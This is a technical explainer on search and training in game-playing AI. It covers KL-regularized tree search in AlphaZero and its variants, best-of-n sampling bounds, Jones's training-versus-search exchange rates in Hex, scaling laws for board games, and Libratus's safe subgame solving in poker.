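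RMCTS's main advantage is speed. Its tree doesn't depend on the results of earlier simulations, so the network can evaluate whole layers of positions in one batch. In Othello, searching one position with 1,024 simulations took 8.9 milliseconds, compared with 390 for the standard method. The standard method chooses its simulations better, but in Othello, Connect-4 and Dots-and-Boxes, Frankston and Howard found that RMCTS trained networks of the same quality in roughly a third of the time.

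The anchor can also differ from move to move. Weichart (2025), in *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, runs Grill and colleagues' argument backwards. The method starts from a selection rule without a prior, finds the penalty that the rule implicitly optimizes, measures that penalty relative to the prior, and turns the result back into a selection rule. One of the resulting rules replaces AlphaZero's bonus with

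$$c_1\,p(a)\,\sigma(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)} + c_2\,p(a)\,\frac{\ln N}{1+n(a)},$$

where $\sigma(a)$ is the standard deviation of the values that move $a$ has returned. The first part has the usual $1/\sqrt{N}$ decay, but it is small for moves with consistent results. The second part fades much faster, roughly as $(\ln N)/N$. The prior therefore loses its hold sooner on moves whose values are already clear, and the search spends more of its effort on the uncertain ones.

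Weichart tested the rule on simplified Atari games, training with 64 simulations per move and then scoring the network without search. The rule beat AlphaZero's on two games with random elements and did about as well on the deterministic ones, with no measurable extra computation. Weichart also reports gains on a small version of shogi. The paper has no results for chess or full-size Go, where searches use more simulations and the priors are much better.

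In the Gumbel version of AlphaZero by Danihelka and colleagues, the anchor weakens faster. The equivalent $\lambda$ is one divided by the multiplier on the value. That multiplier grows with the visit count of the most-visited move, so $\lambda$ falls roughly as $1/N$. T's lead of 0.10 in value cancels R's advantage of 9,000 to 1 in the prior once the search has visited T and some move has about 41 visits.

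### How training compounds the departure

During training, each search starts from a prior that has already absorbed earlier searches. The effect is easiest to calculate with the KL divergence the other way round, as $\mathrm{KL}(y,p)$, a form that many reinforcement-learning methods use. The solution is then a softmax,

$$y(a) \propto p(a)\,e^{q(a)/\lambda}.$$

The two solutions differ greatly for a move like T, although Grill and colleagues call them slightly different. With $\lambda = 0.044$ and all values known, the softmax gives T only 0.09%, against 55% for AlphaZero's form. AlphaZero's penalty weights each move by its prior, so raising T's probability from near zero barely changes the penalty, which comes instead from taking probability away from R and S. The softmax form weights each move by its new probability, so giving an unlikely move a high probability incurs a large penalty.

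Now suppose that the network learns this policy perfectly and uses it as the prior for the next round. If the values and $\lambda$ stay the same, the policy after $k$ rounds is

$$y_k(a) \propto p(a)\,e^{k\,q(a)/\lambda}.$$

Each round multiplies T's odds against R by $e^{0.10/0.044}$, or about 9.7. The odds start at 1 to 9,000, so four rounds bring them almost to even.

| Rounds of training | R | S | T |
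|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 85% | 15% | 0.09% |
| 2 | 78% | 21% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 65% | 28% | 7% |
| 4 | 38% | 26% | 37% |
| 5 | 9% | 9% | 82% |

Each round limits how far the policy moves from the previous one, but the total change from the original policy has no limit. Four rounds at $\lambda$ give exactly the same policy as one round at $\lambda/4$. Since $\lambda$ falls as $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of simulations, reaching that policy in one round would take 16 times as many simulations, or 12,800 instead of 800.

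In practice the values change between rounds. *Improved Regret Bound and Experience Replay in Regularized Policy Iteration* (2021) notes that updates of this kind can use a running sum of the value estimates. Errors that vary between rounds partly cancel in this sum, but a constant error accumulates just as a real advantage does. If T were really worth 0.50 and the evaluation kept returning 0.60, the table would be the same.

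The calculation also assumes that T's value is known in each round. In AlphaZero's training, the target for an unvisited move is zero, which would push T's prior further down. If it fell to 0.00001, T's first visit would come after about 2.6 million simulations instead of 28,400. AlphaZero's root noise can prevent this. If the noise gave a tenth of its weight to T and another tenth to S, T's prior would be 0.025 for that search. The search would try T after about 40 simulations and give it more than half of its 800 visits, and training would then raise the network's prior for T considerably. Compounding can therefore lower or raise the prior of an unlikely good move, depending on whether an early search visits it.

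A second penalty can stop the policy from drifting indefinitely. Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, add a reward for entropy, which is high when a policy spreads its probability over many moves. With weight $\beta$ on the KL penalty and $h$ on entropy, each round gives

$$y(a) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{q(a) + \beta\ln p(a)}{h+\beta}\right).$$

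Each round now multiplies the influence of the old prior by $\beta/(h+\beta)$. If the values are fixed, the policy converges to one proportional to $e^{q(a)/h}$, whatever the starting prior was, and never becomes an argmax. With $h = 0.05$, the example would end at 75% for T, 15% for S and 10% for R.

The entropy term matters most in games where good play has to be random. In matching pennies, each player secretly picks heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. Neither player should be predictable, so the best policy is to pick each side half the time. Ota and colleagues prove that if both players use this update and start near that policy, they converge to it when $h(h+2\beta) > 1$. In their simulations with $\beta = 1$, the policies converged at $h = 0.5$ and kept cycling at $h = 0.3$. Small steps alone, with $h = 0$, do not meet the condition for any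 $\beta$.

The training program, KLENT, uses no search. A network estimates the value of every move directly, and the formula above turns those estimates into the next policy. On five board games, including 9×9 Go, Hex and Othello, KLENT trained up to four times as efficiently as existing methods. Many small updates can therefore produce large policy improvements without tree search, at least in games of this size.

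### A simpler search with a known limit

Best-of-$n$ sampling, a common method for language models, draws $n$ answers from the model, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. It is an argmax over a random sample, and its distance from the model has a simple upper limit,

$$\mathrm{KL} \le \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}(y,p)$ is the KL divergence from the chosen answers to the model's own. It is at most 1.4 nats for $n = 10$ and 5.9 nats for $n = 1{,}000$. Once $n$ is large, each doubling of $n$ raises this limit by at most about 0.7 nats.

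Researchers had often treated this formula as the exact divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely answers, the true divergence cannot exceed $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing with $n$. The bound is nearly exact when every answer is so unlikely that the sample rarely contains the same one twice, which is often true of long texts but usually not of moves in a board game.

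In the example with R, S and T, choosing the best of 1,000 moves drawn from the prior selects T about 9.5% of the time and S nearly all the rest. The resulting distribution is 2.6 nats from the prior, less than half the bound. An even chance of finding T requires about 6,900 samples. Always playing T would be 9.2 nats from the prior, which the bound rules out for any $n$ below about 27,000.

The limit is much looser in the direction that AlphaZero's penalty uses. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives a bound of $n - 1 - \ln n$ for $\mathrm{KL}(p,y)$, which is 992 nats at $n = 1{,}000$. Best-of-$n$ can almost eliminate an answer that the model usually gives. In the example, it returns R only if all 1,000 samples are R, which has a probability of about $10^{-46}$. AlphaZero's search would still give R most of its visits after 1,000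 simulations.

A softer version of best-of-$n$ also shows why repeated small steps can be cheap. It draws $n$ samples and then picks one at random, with probability proportional to $e^{q/\lambda}$. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the result approaches the softmax policy from the previous section, and that the remaining KL divergence is at most

$$\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{\mathrm{CV}^2}{n}\right).$$

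CV is the standard deviation of $e^{q/\lambda}$ under the prior, divided by its mean. For one round of the example, $\mathrm{CV}^2$ is 0.03, so ten samples bring the bound down to 0.003 nats. Reaching the four-round policy in a single step requires a $\lambda$ a quarter as large, which raises $\mathrm{CV}^2$ to about 1,350. Getting the bound below 0.1 nats would then take about 13,000 samples. Needing fewer samples with four rounds depends on the network retaining each small gain through training, and the first gain only raises T's probability from 0.01% to 0.09%. Ten samples will almost never contain T, so the network would have to learn this increase from many searches of the same or similar positions.

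## Exchange rates between training and search in board games

Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero's network for 40 days on 29 million games of self-play. In DeepMind's internal tournament in 2017, the finished network was rated 3,055 Elo when it played its most probable move without search, about 90 points below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui in 2015, which used search. With search, at five seconds a move, the same network was rated 5,185. That was 327 points above AlphaGo Master, a program that had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

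A gap of 2,130 Elo points means odds of more than 200,000 to 1. No match of practical length could measure such odds directly, so the figure depends on results against programs of intermediate strength. In the earlier three-day run, 1,600 simulations took about 0.4 seconds. At that speed, five seconds would allow 20,000 simulations, or about 14 doublings from a single evaluation, so each doubling of search would have added roughly 150 Elo on average. The 40-day network was twice as deep and probably slower, so it probably ran fewer simulations and gained somewhat more from each doubling.

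A network's strength depends on its design as well as on compute. Silver and colleagues also trained four network designs on one fixed set of self-play games and gave each five seconds a move. Switching to a residual design, in which layers add corrections to their input, gained over 600 Elo. Merging the policy and value networks into one gained about 600 more. An exchange rate between training and search therefore applies to one family of networks, and a better design can change it.

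The AlphaZero preprint by Silver and colleagues plotted the ratings of AlphaZero, Stockfish and the shogi program Elmo against thinking time per move, starting from 40 milliseconds. At their usual speeds, AlphaZero examines about 3,200 chess positions in that time and Stockfish about 2.8 million. AlphaZero's rating rose faster with extra time than either opponent's, which Silver and colleagues took as evidence against the common belief that alpha-beta search was inherently better for these games. The result is from 2017, when Stockfish still used a hand-written evaluation function.

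Chess engines generally gain less from each extra second of search. With 35 legal moves per position, even best-case alpha-beta search takes about six times as much work for each additional turn of depth, so doubling the time adds about 0.4 of a turn. Real engines search deeper because they also skip lines without proving them irrelevant. Draws reduce the gains further. Many people believe that chess is a draw with best play, and when two engines seldom lose, additional depth can do little to improve their results.

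### Measuring the trade in Hex

These results don't show how much training a given amount of search replaces. Jones measured this in Hex, which is simple enough to run quickly on a GPU and gets steadily harder as the board grows. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style agents on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, with networks ranging from one layer of a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024, and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. The snapshots played each other in matches of 1,024 games, half with each colour. The best matched MoHex, a perfect player whose rating he set at zero Elo. Training took about 500 GPU-hours and evaluation about 100.

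For each board size, Jones took the best rating reached at each level of training compute. This curve, which he calls the compute frontier, is flat near random play, then rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, and flattens at a rating of zero. In the rising section, each tenfold increase in training compute adds about 500 Elo. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by seven and the compute needed to improve on random play by four. On the 9×9 board, training to near-perfect play took a little under three hours on one GPU.

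To check that cycles among the agents hadn't distorted the ratings, Jones repeated the evaluation with every agent playing a single top-rated opponent. The curves were noisier but had a similar shape, and the slope was 600 Elo instead of 500.

All these agents searched a tree of 64 positions per move, both in training and in evaluation. To measure the trade-off, Jones took snapshots of the 9×9 agents and varied the tree they used in play from 1 position to 512. Each snapshot's rating followed an S-shaped curve as the tree grew, so the returns to search eventually diminished here too. The combinations of training and test-time compute that gave the same rating lie on straight lines on logarithmic scales. Each tenfold increase in training compute reduces the test-time compute needed for a given rating by a factor of about 15, until the tree has shrunk to one position. If this rate held across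 the full range, about 200 times the training compute would replace a 512-position tree entirely.

The exchange rate compares ratios, and the absolute amounts of compute are very different. Suppose an agent took $10^{16}$ arithmetic operations to train and uses 500,000 to evaluate a position. Growing the search tree from 20 positions to 300 adds $1.4 \times 10^8$ operations per move. Getting the same gain from training would take roughly ten times the original training compute, or another $9 \times 10^{16}$ operations. Jones's explanation, that search has to optimize for one position and training for all of them, accounts for this difference in scale. It doesn't explain why the search factor is 15 rather than, say, 3 or 100.

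His two results together give an estimate for search alone. If 15 times the search adds as much as ten times the training, about 500 Elo, then ten times the search adds about 425 Elo and one doubling adds about 128. That is between the gain of a little over 100 Elo per doubling for the chess network in the first section and the estimated 150 for AlphaGo Zero. The agreement is encouraging, but each number comes from a different game and a different set of opponents.

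Jones's search also follows the prior less closely than AlphaZero's. He computed move probabilities from Grill and colleagues' exact formula and found that the best exploration constant was about 1/16, where earlier work had used 2. For 64 simulations on an empty 9×9 board, this lowers the penalty weight $\lambda_N$ from 0.11 to about 0.003, so fairly small differences in value can outweigh the network's prior. He was unsure whether the low constant was peculiar to his setup or resulted from using the formula. He therefore measured the exchange rate for a search that is close to an argmax over values, and the rate could differ for a search that stays closer to the prior.

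### When extra training pays for itself

A developer pays for training once and for search on every move, so the better choice depends on how many moves the agent will make. Suppose one agent costs $T$ to train and $s$ per move to run. A second agent of equal strength has ten times the training and one-fifteenth of the search. After $m$ moves, the two have cost

$$T + ms \qquad\text{and}\qquad 10T + \frac{ms}{15}.$$

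The totals are equal when $9T = \tfrac{14}{15}\,ms$, which gives

$$m \approx 9.6\,\frac{T}{s}.$$

Beyond that number of moves, the agent with more training is cheaper.

The first row of the table uses the Hex figures above, with a 300-position tree. The other two rows apply the Hex rate to AlphaZero's chess program. These two rows are hypothetical because nobody measured the rate for that program. They are based on 44 million training games of about 80 turns, with 800 simulations per turn, and count only the positions evaluated.

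| Agent | Training cost $T$ | Search cost per move $s$ | Moves to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex, tree of 300 positions | $10^{16}$ operations | $1.5 \times 10^8$ operations | 640 million |
| Chess, one minute a move | $2.8 \times 10^{12}$ positions | 4.8 million positions | 5.7 million |
| Chess, 800 simulations a move | $2.8 \times 10^{12}$ positions | 800 positions | 34 billion |

At 40 moves per game, 5.7 million moves is about 140,000 games. DeepMind's match against Stockfish lasted 100 games, so for that match alone, long searches reached the same strength with far less compute than extra training would have needed. An engine that the public uses for analysis every day could pass 5.7 million moves quickly, and after that more training would use less compute overall.

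An amount of training between the original and ten times as much is usually better than either. On Jones's lines of equal strength, 1% more training saves about 1.18% of the search (1.18 is the base-10 logarithm of 15). Total compute is therefore lowest when training uses 1.18 times as much compute as all the search over the agent's lifetime, or about 54% of the total for training and 46% for search. At the break-even point, both agents above use 10.6$T$ in total, while an agent of the same strength with three times the original training would use only about 5.6$T$.

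These calculations assume that an operation in training is equivalent to one in search and that time doesn't matter. In a real match the clock limits the search, so searching more within a minute requires more hardware. Once the search tree is down to a single position, further training makes the agent stronger but can't reduce search compute any further.

### Strength as the highest of many draws

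Jones noticed that an agent with twice the training compute of its opponent wins about two-thirds of the time. The same is true in a simple game where each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. If one player draws 200 numbers and the other 100, each of the 300 is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins with probability 2/3. In general, a player with $a$ draws beats a player with $b$ draws with probability $a/(a+b)$. Ten times the compute gives odds of 10 to 1, a difference of exactly 400 Elo.

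Jones, who credits Paul Christiano with pointing this out, suggests that Hex might reduce to each agent having a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, with the win going to the agent that picks the better strategy. On that view, adding compute means choosing the best of a larger number of strategies.

If this were right, Elo would be a poor measure of how much better the chosen strategies are. Suppose the numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of 100 draws is 0.990 on average, and the best of 200 is 0.995. The player with 200 draws is ahead by only 0.005 on average but still wins two games out of three. Each further doubling raises the rating by the same amount but improves quality by only about half as much as the one before.

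If the draws come from the agent's prior, the toy game is also best-of-$n$ sampling. Each doubling of $n$ then adds 120 Elo and, as long as repeated draws are rare, about 0.7 nats of KL divergence from the prior. The agent would therefore gain about 170 Elo per nat, however far it had already moved from the prior.

The toy game differs from real games in two ways. First, its players compare true numbers, while a game-playing agent picks the candidate with the highest *estimated* value. With noisy estimates, the player with twice as many draws would still usually have the higher estimate, but its chosen strategy would less reliably be the better one, so it would win fewer than two games in three. Second, the toy game has no ceiling, whereas Hex agents stop improving once they play perfectly.

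The numerical match is also loose. A slope of 500 Elo per tenfold increase means doubling training gives a 70% win rate, and the slope of 600 from the second evaluation gives 74%. The search rate derived above, 128 Elo per doubling, gives 68%, which is the closest to the toy game. Many processes could produce a slope in this range, and Jones says that on his evidence the match can only count as "serendipity". He hoped someone would check it in other games.

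### The rate in other games

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, measured the training side of the exchange rate in Connect Four and Pentago. In Pentago, players try to get five in a row and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. Connect Four has at most 7 moves per position, while Pentago has up to 288. Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero agents with small networks of varying width, ran each setup six times, and rated 1,326 agents in Connect Four and 714 in Pentago.

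Neumann and Gros define strength so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of winning, which makes a tenfold difference in strength equal to 400 Elo. In both games, strength grew as training compute to the power 0.55. Ten times the compute therefore adds 220 Elo, and a player trained with twice the compute of its opponent wins about 59% of games. They estimate the same exponent at about 1.3 in Jones's Hex data, while the toy game requires exactly 1, so the two-thirds rule does not hold in general.

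Neumann and Gros don't know why their exponent is so much lower. They suggest that the cause may be the choice of games, or that Jones made his networks deeper as well as wider. They also chose not to tune the training settings, which may have reduced efficiency somewhat.

They didn't vary the search at test time, so their results give no exchange rate, but they show how much the rate could change. If search in these games were worth 425 Elo per tenfold increase, as in Hex, ten times the training would replace only about 3.3 times the search. The extra training would save compute overall after about $13\,T/s$ moves, and the mix that uses the least total compute would put about a third of it into training.

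Network size also complicates the comparison. Neumann and Gros found that the network size that gives the strongest agent for a training budget grows as compute to the power 0.62 or 0.63. Ten times the compute therefore calls for a network about four times as large, and in networks like theirs, each evaluation takes about four times as much compute. The larger network uses less compute at test time only if the search tree shrinks by more than a factor of four. A developer who expects a lot of search should therefore train a smaller network for longer than the training budget alone would suggest. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero both have much smaller networks than the fitted trend predicts for their compute. This would make sense for programs that have to search quickly, but the prediction extrapolates from tiny networks over many orders of magnitude.

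Using a larger network can even make an agent weaker. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) trained agents on checkers and on Oware, a game of sowing and capturing seeds, with 300 simulations per move throughout. Strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. The agents had not reached perfect play, since others trained on Oware with different settings got higher ratings.

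The proposed explanation is that Checkers and Oware games converge on a fairly small set of endings, which therefore appear very often in the training data, whereas Connect Four and Pentago games branch out and rarely share late positions. In Checkers and Oware, the larger networks evaluated late positions more accurately but early ones less accurately, although the early ones matter more for the result. The evidence for this explanation is mainly correlational. In such games, adding parameters wouldn't reduce the amount of search needed and might increase it.

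The choice of training positions also matters for chess without search. Neumann and Gros cite work by Ruoss and colleagues (2024), who trained transformers to play chess from annotated human games. The transformers solved chess puzzles considerably better when training positions were sampled evenly than when they were sampled by how often people reach them. This fits Jones's explanation of the trade, because a network without search must already have learned what to do in an unusual position.

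### Search inside the training budget

Much of AlphaZero's training compute goes to search, so developers face a similar trade-off during training. More simulations per training move give the network better targets, but a fixed budget then leaves compute for fewer positions and updates. Ota and colleagues measured this trade-off for AlphaZero on a 9×9 Go board, counting compute in steps of the game simulator, including steps inside the search. The table gives win rates against a fixed network, with no search on either side.

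| Simulations per training move | Win rate after 800 million steps | Win rate after 4,800 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 18% |
| 4 | 61% | 85% |
| 8 | 69% | 86% |
| 16 | 57% | 89% |
| 32 | 34% | 83% |
| 64 | 15% | 72% |

Eight simulations worked best with the smaller budget, and 16 worked best with the larger one. A developer with more compute should apparently use part of it for deeper searches and part for more updates. On the full-size board, 16 simulations worked best of the four settings tested, the highest of which was 256.

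At one end of the table, agents with 64 simulations were still improving when training ended and were limited mainly by too few updates. At the other end, agents with 2 simulations stayed between 17% and 19% from 1,600 million steps onwards. More training doesn't fix this problem with very small searches, which Danihelka and colleagues described.

Ota and colleagues' program KLENT, which trains without any search, reached 89% after 800 million steps, while AlphaZero needed about 4 billion with its best setting. Ota and colleagues caution that this result is about efficiency, and that AlphaZero might still perform better with thousands of processors.

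### Adding search to networks that trained without it

A network trained without search can still play better when search is added at test time. Ota and colleagues combined KLENT's trained network with the tree search from the Gumbel version of AlphaZero and tested it on 9×9 Go with 0 to 800 simulations, against an opponent that always used 800. KLENT's win rate rose as it used more simulations. The search needs a value for each position, which KLENT's network doesn't output directly, so they averaged the network's move values, weighted by its move probabilities.

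KLENT also kept its advantage from training when both players could search. It beat the fixed network in 89% of games without search on either side, and in 89% with 800 simulations on both sides. AlphaZero, trained with the same budget and 32 simulations per move, won 34% without search and 7% with it. The comparison isn't exact, because the fixed opponent picked its moves at random from its policy in the games without search. Across five board games with 800 simulations each, KLENT averaged 77%, against 54% for the Gumbel version and 32% for AlphaZero.

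Timings from these tests help correct the break-even calculation. Choosing a move took 0.0007 seconds without search and 1.39 seconds with 800 simulations, nearly 2,000 times as long. A simulation therefore took on average more than twice as long as a plain call to the network, so counting simulations alone would underestimate the time search takes.

*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) tested search on a wider range of games. The researchers used a language model to write and refine tree-search programs in five separate runs. They then added each program to small networks trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that doesn't use search. The table shows the average score of the network with search against the same network without it, counting a draw as half a win.

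| Game | 100 simulations | 400 simulations | 1,600 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gomoku | 96.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Hex, 13×13 | 81.1% | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| Shogi | 59.6% | 81.3% | 98.9% |
| Othello | 47.7% | 86.6% | 87.5% |
| Checkers | 50.0% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Go, 9×9 | 77.6% | 73.6% | 66.1% |
| Chess | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

By the Elo formula, 1,600 simulations added over 900 points in Hex but only about 115 in Go. In chess they added nothing, because the games ended in draws by repetition. The apparent decline in Go is within the spread between runs, but there is no sign of the steady gain per doubling that Jones's results would predict. These networks were small and weak, so the figures provide little evidence about how much search adds to a strong Go or chess network. They do show that the benefit of search depends heavily on the network as well as the game.

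Li and colleagues also had the language model write evaluation rules for each game. In 13×13 Hex, search with these rules beat search with the network in every game, at every budget from 100 to 1,600 simulations. The rules also won every game when neither side searched, so they won because they were the better source of knowledge, not because search made up for a lack of training.

Search made the rules stronger, but only reliably with a large budget. On average, the rules with search scored 57% against the rules alone at 100 simulations and 97% at 1,600. In one of the five runs, the player with search scored 11.5% at 100 simulations. Its value estimate counted how many more cells a player needed for a connection, so it rated edge and centre cells equally if they lay on equally short paths. The prior favoured the centre, which broke such ties correctly, but the short search overrode it. At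 1,600 simulations, the same player searched deep enough to identify connections the opponent couldn't block, and it won every game.

Neither the rules nor the network won a game against KataHex, a specialized neural-network engine for Hex, at any search budget. If Jones's factor of seven per board size continued up to 13×13, perfect play at that size would need about 2,400 times the training compute of the 9×9 board, or some 300 days on his graphics card instead of three hours. Li and colleagues conclude that search improves on the evaluation it uses but can't supply knowledge that the evaluation lacks.

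## Search in poker and other games with hidden information

In chess and Go, where both players see the whole position, a search can look for the move with the highest value. In poker, neither player sees the other's cards, and the value of a bet depends on how often the player would make the same bet with other cards. The opponent can fold every time if a player bets only with strong hands, and can call if the player also bets with every weak hand. Good play mixes strong hands and bluffs at the right frequencies, which argmax can't do because it always returns a single action.

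Search in these games therefore aims at an equilibrium, usually one in which both players randomize. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy and takes both seats equally often doesn't lose on average, even to an opponent who knows the strategy's probabilities but not the outcome of each random draw. A strategy's exploitability, its average loss to the best response, measures how far it falls short of this standard.

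### When correct values give a bad strategy

Noam Brown, who helped build most of the poker programs in this section, uses a modified game of rock-paper-scissors to explain why ordinary search fails. In *Equilibrium Finding for Large Adversarial Imperfect-Information Games*, the slides of a talk on his doctoral thesis, he doubles the stakes whenever exactly one player picks scissors. The table shows what the first player wins or loses.

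| First player's choice | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −2 |
| Scissors | −2 | +2 | 0 |

At equilibrium, each player picks rock with probability 0.4, paper with 0.4 and scissors with 0.2. An opponent who always plays rock against this mixture loses 1 to paper 40% of the time and wins 2 from scissors 20% of the time, breaking even on average. An opponent who always plays paper or always plays scissors also breaks even.

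Now suppose the first player chooses in secret and runs a depth-limited search that stops after that choice. The search needs a value for each of the three resulting positions. Under equilibrium play all three are worth 0, so every mixture of moves scores the same. The search might return 0.8 rock, 0.1 paper and 0.1 scissors, which loses 0.6 a round on average to an opponent who plays paper. An argmax would pick a single move, and against the best reply it would lose 1 a round with rock or 2 with paper or scissors.

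In chess, search picks a bad move when the value estimate for that move is wrong. Here the search fails even though the three values are the correct equilibrium values, because they hold only while the first player keeps to the equilibrium frequencies.

The second player can run into trouble too. Suppose a small numerical error has left the first player's strategy at 0.401 rock, 0.4 paper and 0.199 scissors. If the second player solves only the remaining part of the game, called a subgame, and takes those probabilities as given, the best answer is to play paper every time, which earns 0.003 a round. A first player who notices can switch to scissors and win 2 a round.

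### Several values per leaf, or values for beliefs

One remedy lets the opponent choose a strategy at the point where the search stops. Each leaf gets one value for each strategy, and the opponent chooses without knowing which leaf the game has reached. In the example, the opponent's equilibrium strategy gives the three leaves the values 0, 0 and 0, while always playing paper gives −1, 0 and +2. When the search includes both strategies, it gives the mixture with 0.8 rock a value of −0.6.

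Those two strategies aren't enough, because a first player who always picked scissors would do well against both but lose to rock. If the search also includes an opponent who always plays rock and one who always plays scissors, the only mixture that never loses on average is 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. In a large game nobody can list every strategy, so the result depends on whether the program's list includes the opponent's most damaging replies.

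Another remedy is to assign values to beliefs. Rock alone has no fixed value in this game, but a mixture of 0.8 rock, 0.1 paper and 0.1 scissors has a value of −0.6 if the opponent knows the mixture and responds well. Brown explains the idea with a player who holds one card out of 13 ranks and announces a strategy of betting with everything except a 3. The chance of a bet is 12/13. If the player bets, everyone can rule out a 3 and raise the probability of each other rank from 1/13 to 1/12. The public actions and the probabilities of each private hand together form a *public belief state*, which has a definite value that a network can learn to estimate. DeepStack, a poker program from 2017, used values of this kind.

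### Regret minimization

Poker programs compute the mixtures with counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). The program plays against itself and, for every action at every decision, keeps a running total of how much more that action would have earned than the strategy the program used. This total is the action's *regret*. In the next round of self-play, or iteration, the program chooses among the actions with positive regret, with probabilities proportional to their regrets.

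Worked out for the modified rock-paper-scissors, with both players starting from equal probabilities, the first five iterations look like this.

| Iteration | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Average so far (rock, paper, scissors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| 2 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 67%, 17%, 17% |
| 3 | 33% | 67% | 0 | 56%, 33%, 11% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 42%, 50%, 8% |
| 5 | 0 | 60% | 40% | 33%, 52%, 15% |

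Against an equal mixture, rock earns 1/3 a round and is the only choice with positive regret, so both players switch to it. Paper then gains regret because it beats rock, and later scissors gains regret because it beats paper. The strategy keeps cycling, and most single iterations are easy to beat, but the average over all iterations approaches the equilibrium.

Early iterations can make this average slow to improve. Brown gives an example of a decision with three actions worth 0, 1 and −1,000,000. The first iteration gives all three equal probability, for an average payoff of about −333,333, which leaves the two harmless actions with nearly identical large regrets. A fast variant called CFR+ needs 471,407 iterations before it always picks the action worth 1. Weighting each iteration by its number reduces this to 970, because the early iterations soon count for little.

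CFR also fixes the problem of the second player who always answered with paper. The program stops the solver at a random iteration, plays the strategy from that iteration, and uses the beliefs that go with it. That strategy may well be a single action, but the opponent doesn't know where the solver stopped, so they effectively face the average strategy across iterations. Brown reports a proof that this procedure plays an equilibrium if the values for belief states are correct.

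### How Libratus played

Libratus was the first program to beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. The game has about $10^{161}$ decision points when each player starts with $20,000 and can bet any whole number of dollars, so no program can work out a strategy for every one. Brown and Sandholm describe how Libratus divided the work between training and play in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*.

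Before the match, Libratus solved a smaller version of the game that allowed only certain bet sizes and treated similar hands as identical in the last two of the four betting rounds. It sorted the 55 million possible hands of the third round into 2.5 million groups, and the 2.4 billion of the fourth into 1.25 million. Libratus then used a form of CFR that samples the opponent's actions to compute a strategy for this smaller game. Brown and Sandholm call this strategy the *blueprint*.

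Libratus followed the blueprint in the first two betting rounds of a hand, where the blueprint was most detailed, and rounded any unusual bet to the nearest size in the blueprint. In the third round, or earlier if little of the game tree remained, it built a more detailed version of the rest of the hand and solved that in real time, treating every possible combination of private cards separately.

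Solving a subgame this way is risky for the reason the rock-paper-scissors example showed. The simplest method, which Brown and Sandholm call *unsafe*, assumes that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far, so an opponent can exploit it by playing differently. Their safe method lets the opponent choose, at the start of the subgame, between playing on and taking a fixed payoff equal to what their hand was worth under the blueprint. The solver looks for a strategy that gives the opponent as little reason as possible to play on, so the new strategy should be at least about as good as the blueprint against every hand. If the estimated payoffs are wrong by at most $\Delta$, the new strategy's exploitability is at most $2\Delta$ above that of the best strategy for those subgames.

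The safe method also anchors search to a trained policy. It lets the move probabilities shift freely from the prior but limits what the opponent can gain, whereas AlphaZero's penalty limits how far the probabilities can move from it.

The search was also *nested*, meaning that Libratus solved a new subgame each time an opponent bet an amount the blueprint had not considered. For example, if the blueprint had considered only $100 and $200 and the opponent bet $150, the new subgame included the $150 bet. Libratus also varied its own bet sizes by up to 8% from hand to hand, so the professionals had to keep adapting. Overnight, a third part of the program did extra training. It picked about three bet sizes that the professionals had used often and the blueprint handled poorly, computed responses to them, and added the responses to the blueprint.

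### What search added in poker

Calculating exploitability exactly in full-size poker takes too much computation, so Brown and Sandholm measured it in three smaller variants. They expressed it in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand.

| Method | Small two-round game | Large two-round game | Three-round game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | 91.3 | 41.3 | 346 |
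| Unsafe search | 5.5 | 397 | 79.3 |
| Safe search | 22.6 | 9.8 | 72.6 |

Safe search cut exploitability by a factor of four to five in every game. Unsafe search gave the best result in one game but made the blueprint almost ten times more exploitable in another. When the opponent could use a bet size missing from the blueprint, exploitability fell from 1,465 with rounding to 119 with nested safe search. Libratus used unsafe search once per hand, when it first reached the third round, because unsafe search often works well in practice and needs less preparation. After that, it used safe search.

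Brown and Sandholm tested Libratus in the full game against Baby Tartanian8, the strongest earlier poker program. The blueprint alone lost by 8 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a margin of error of 15. With nested search, Libratus won by 63, with a margin of error of 28. The whole lead therefore came from search. It was large for these programs, as Baby Tartanian8 had beaten its two closest rivals by 12 and 24.

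Removing the blueprint's least likely actions in the later rounds also helped, turning the loss of 8 into a win of 18. Brown and Sandholm left this out of the final program's later rounds because it makes play more predictable and so easier to exploit. Moving a strategy closer to always choosing the most likely action can improve its score against one fixed opponent while making it weaker against an opponent who adapts.

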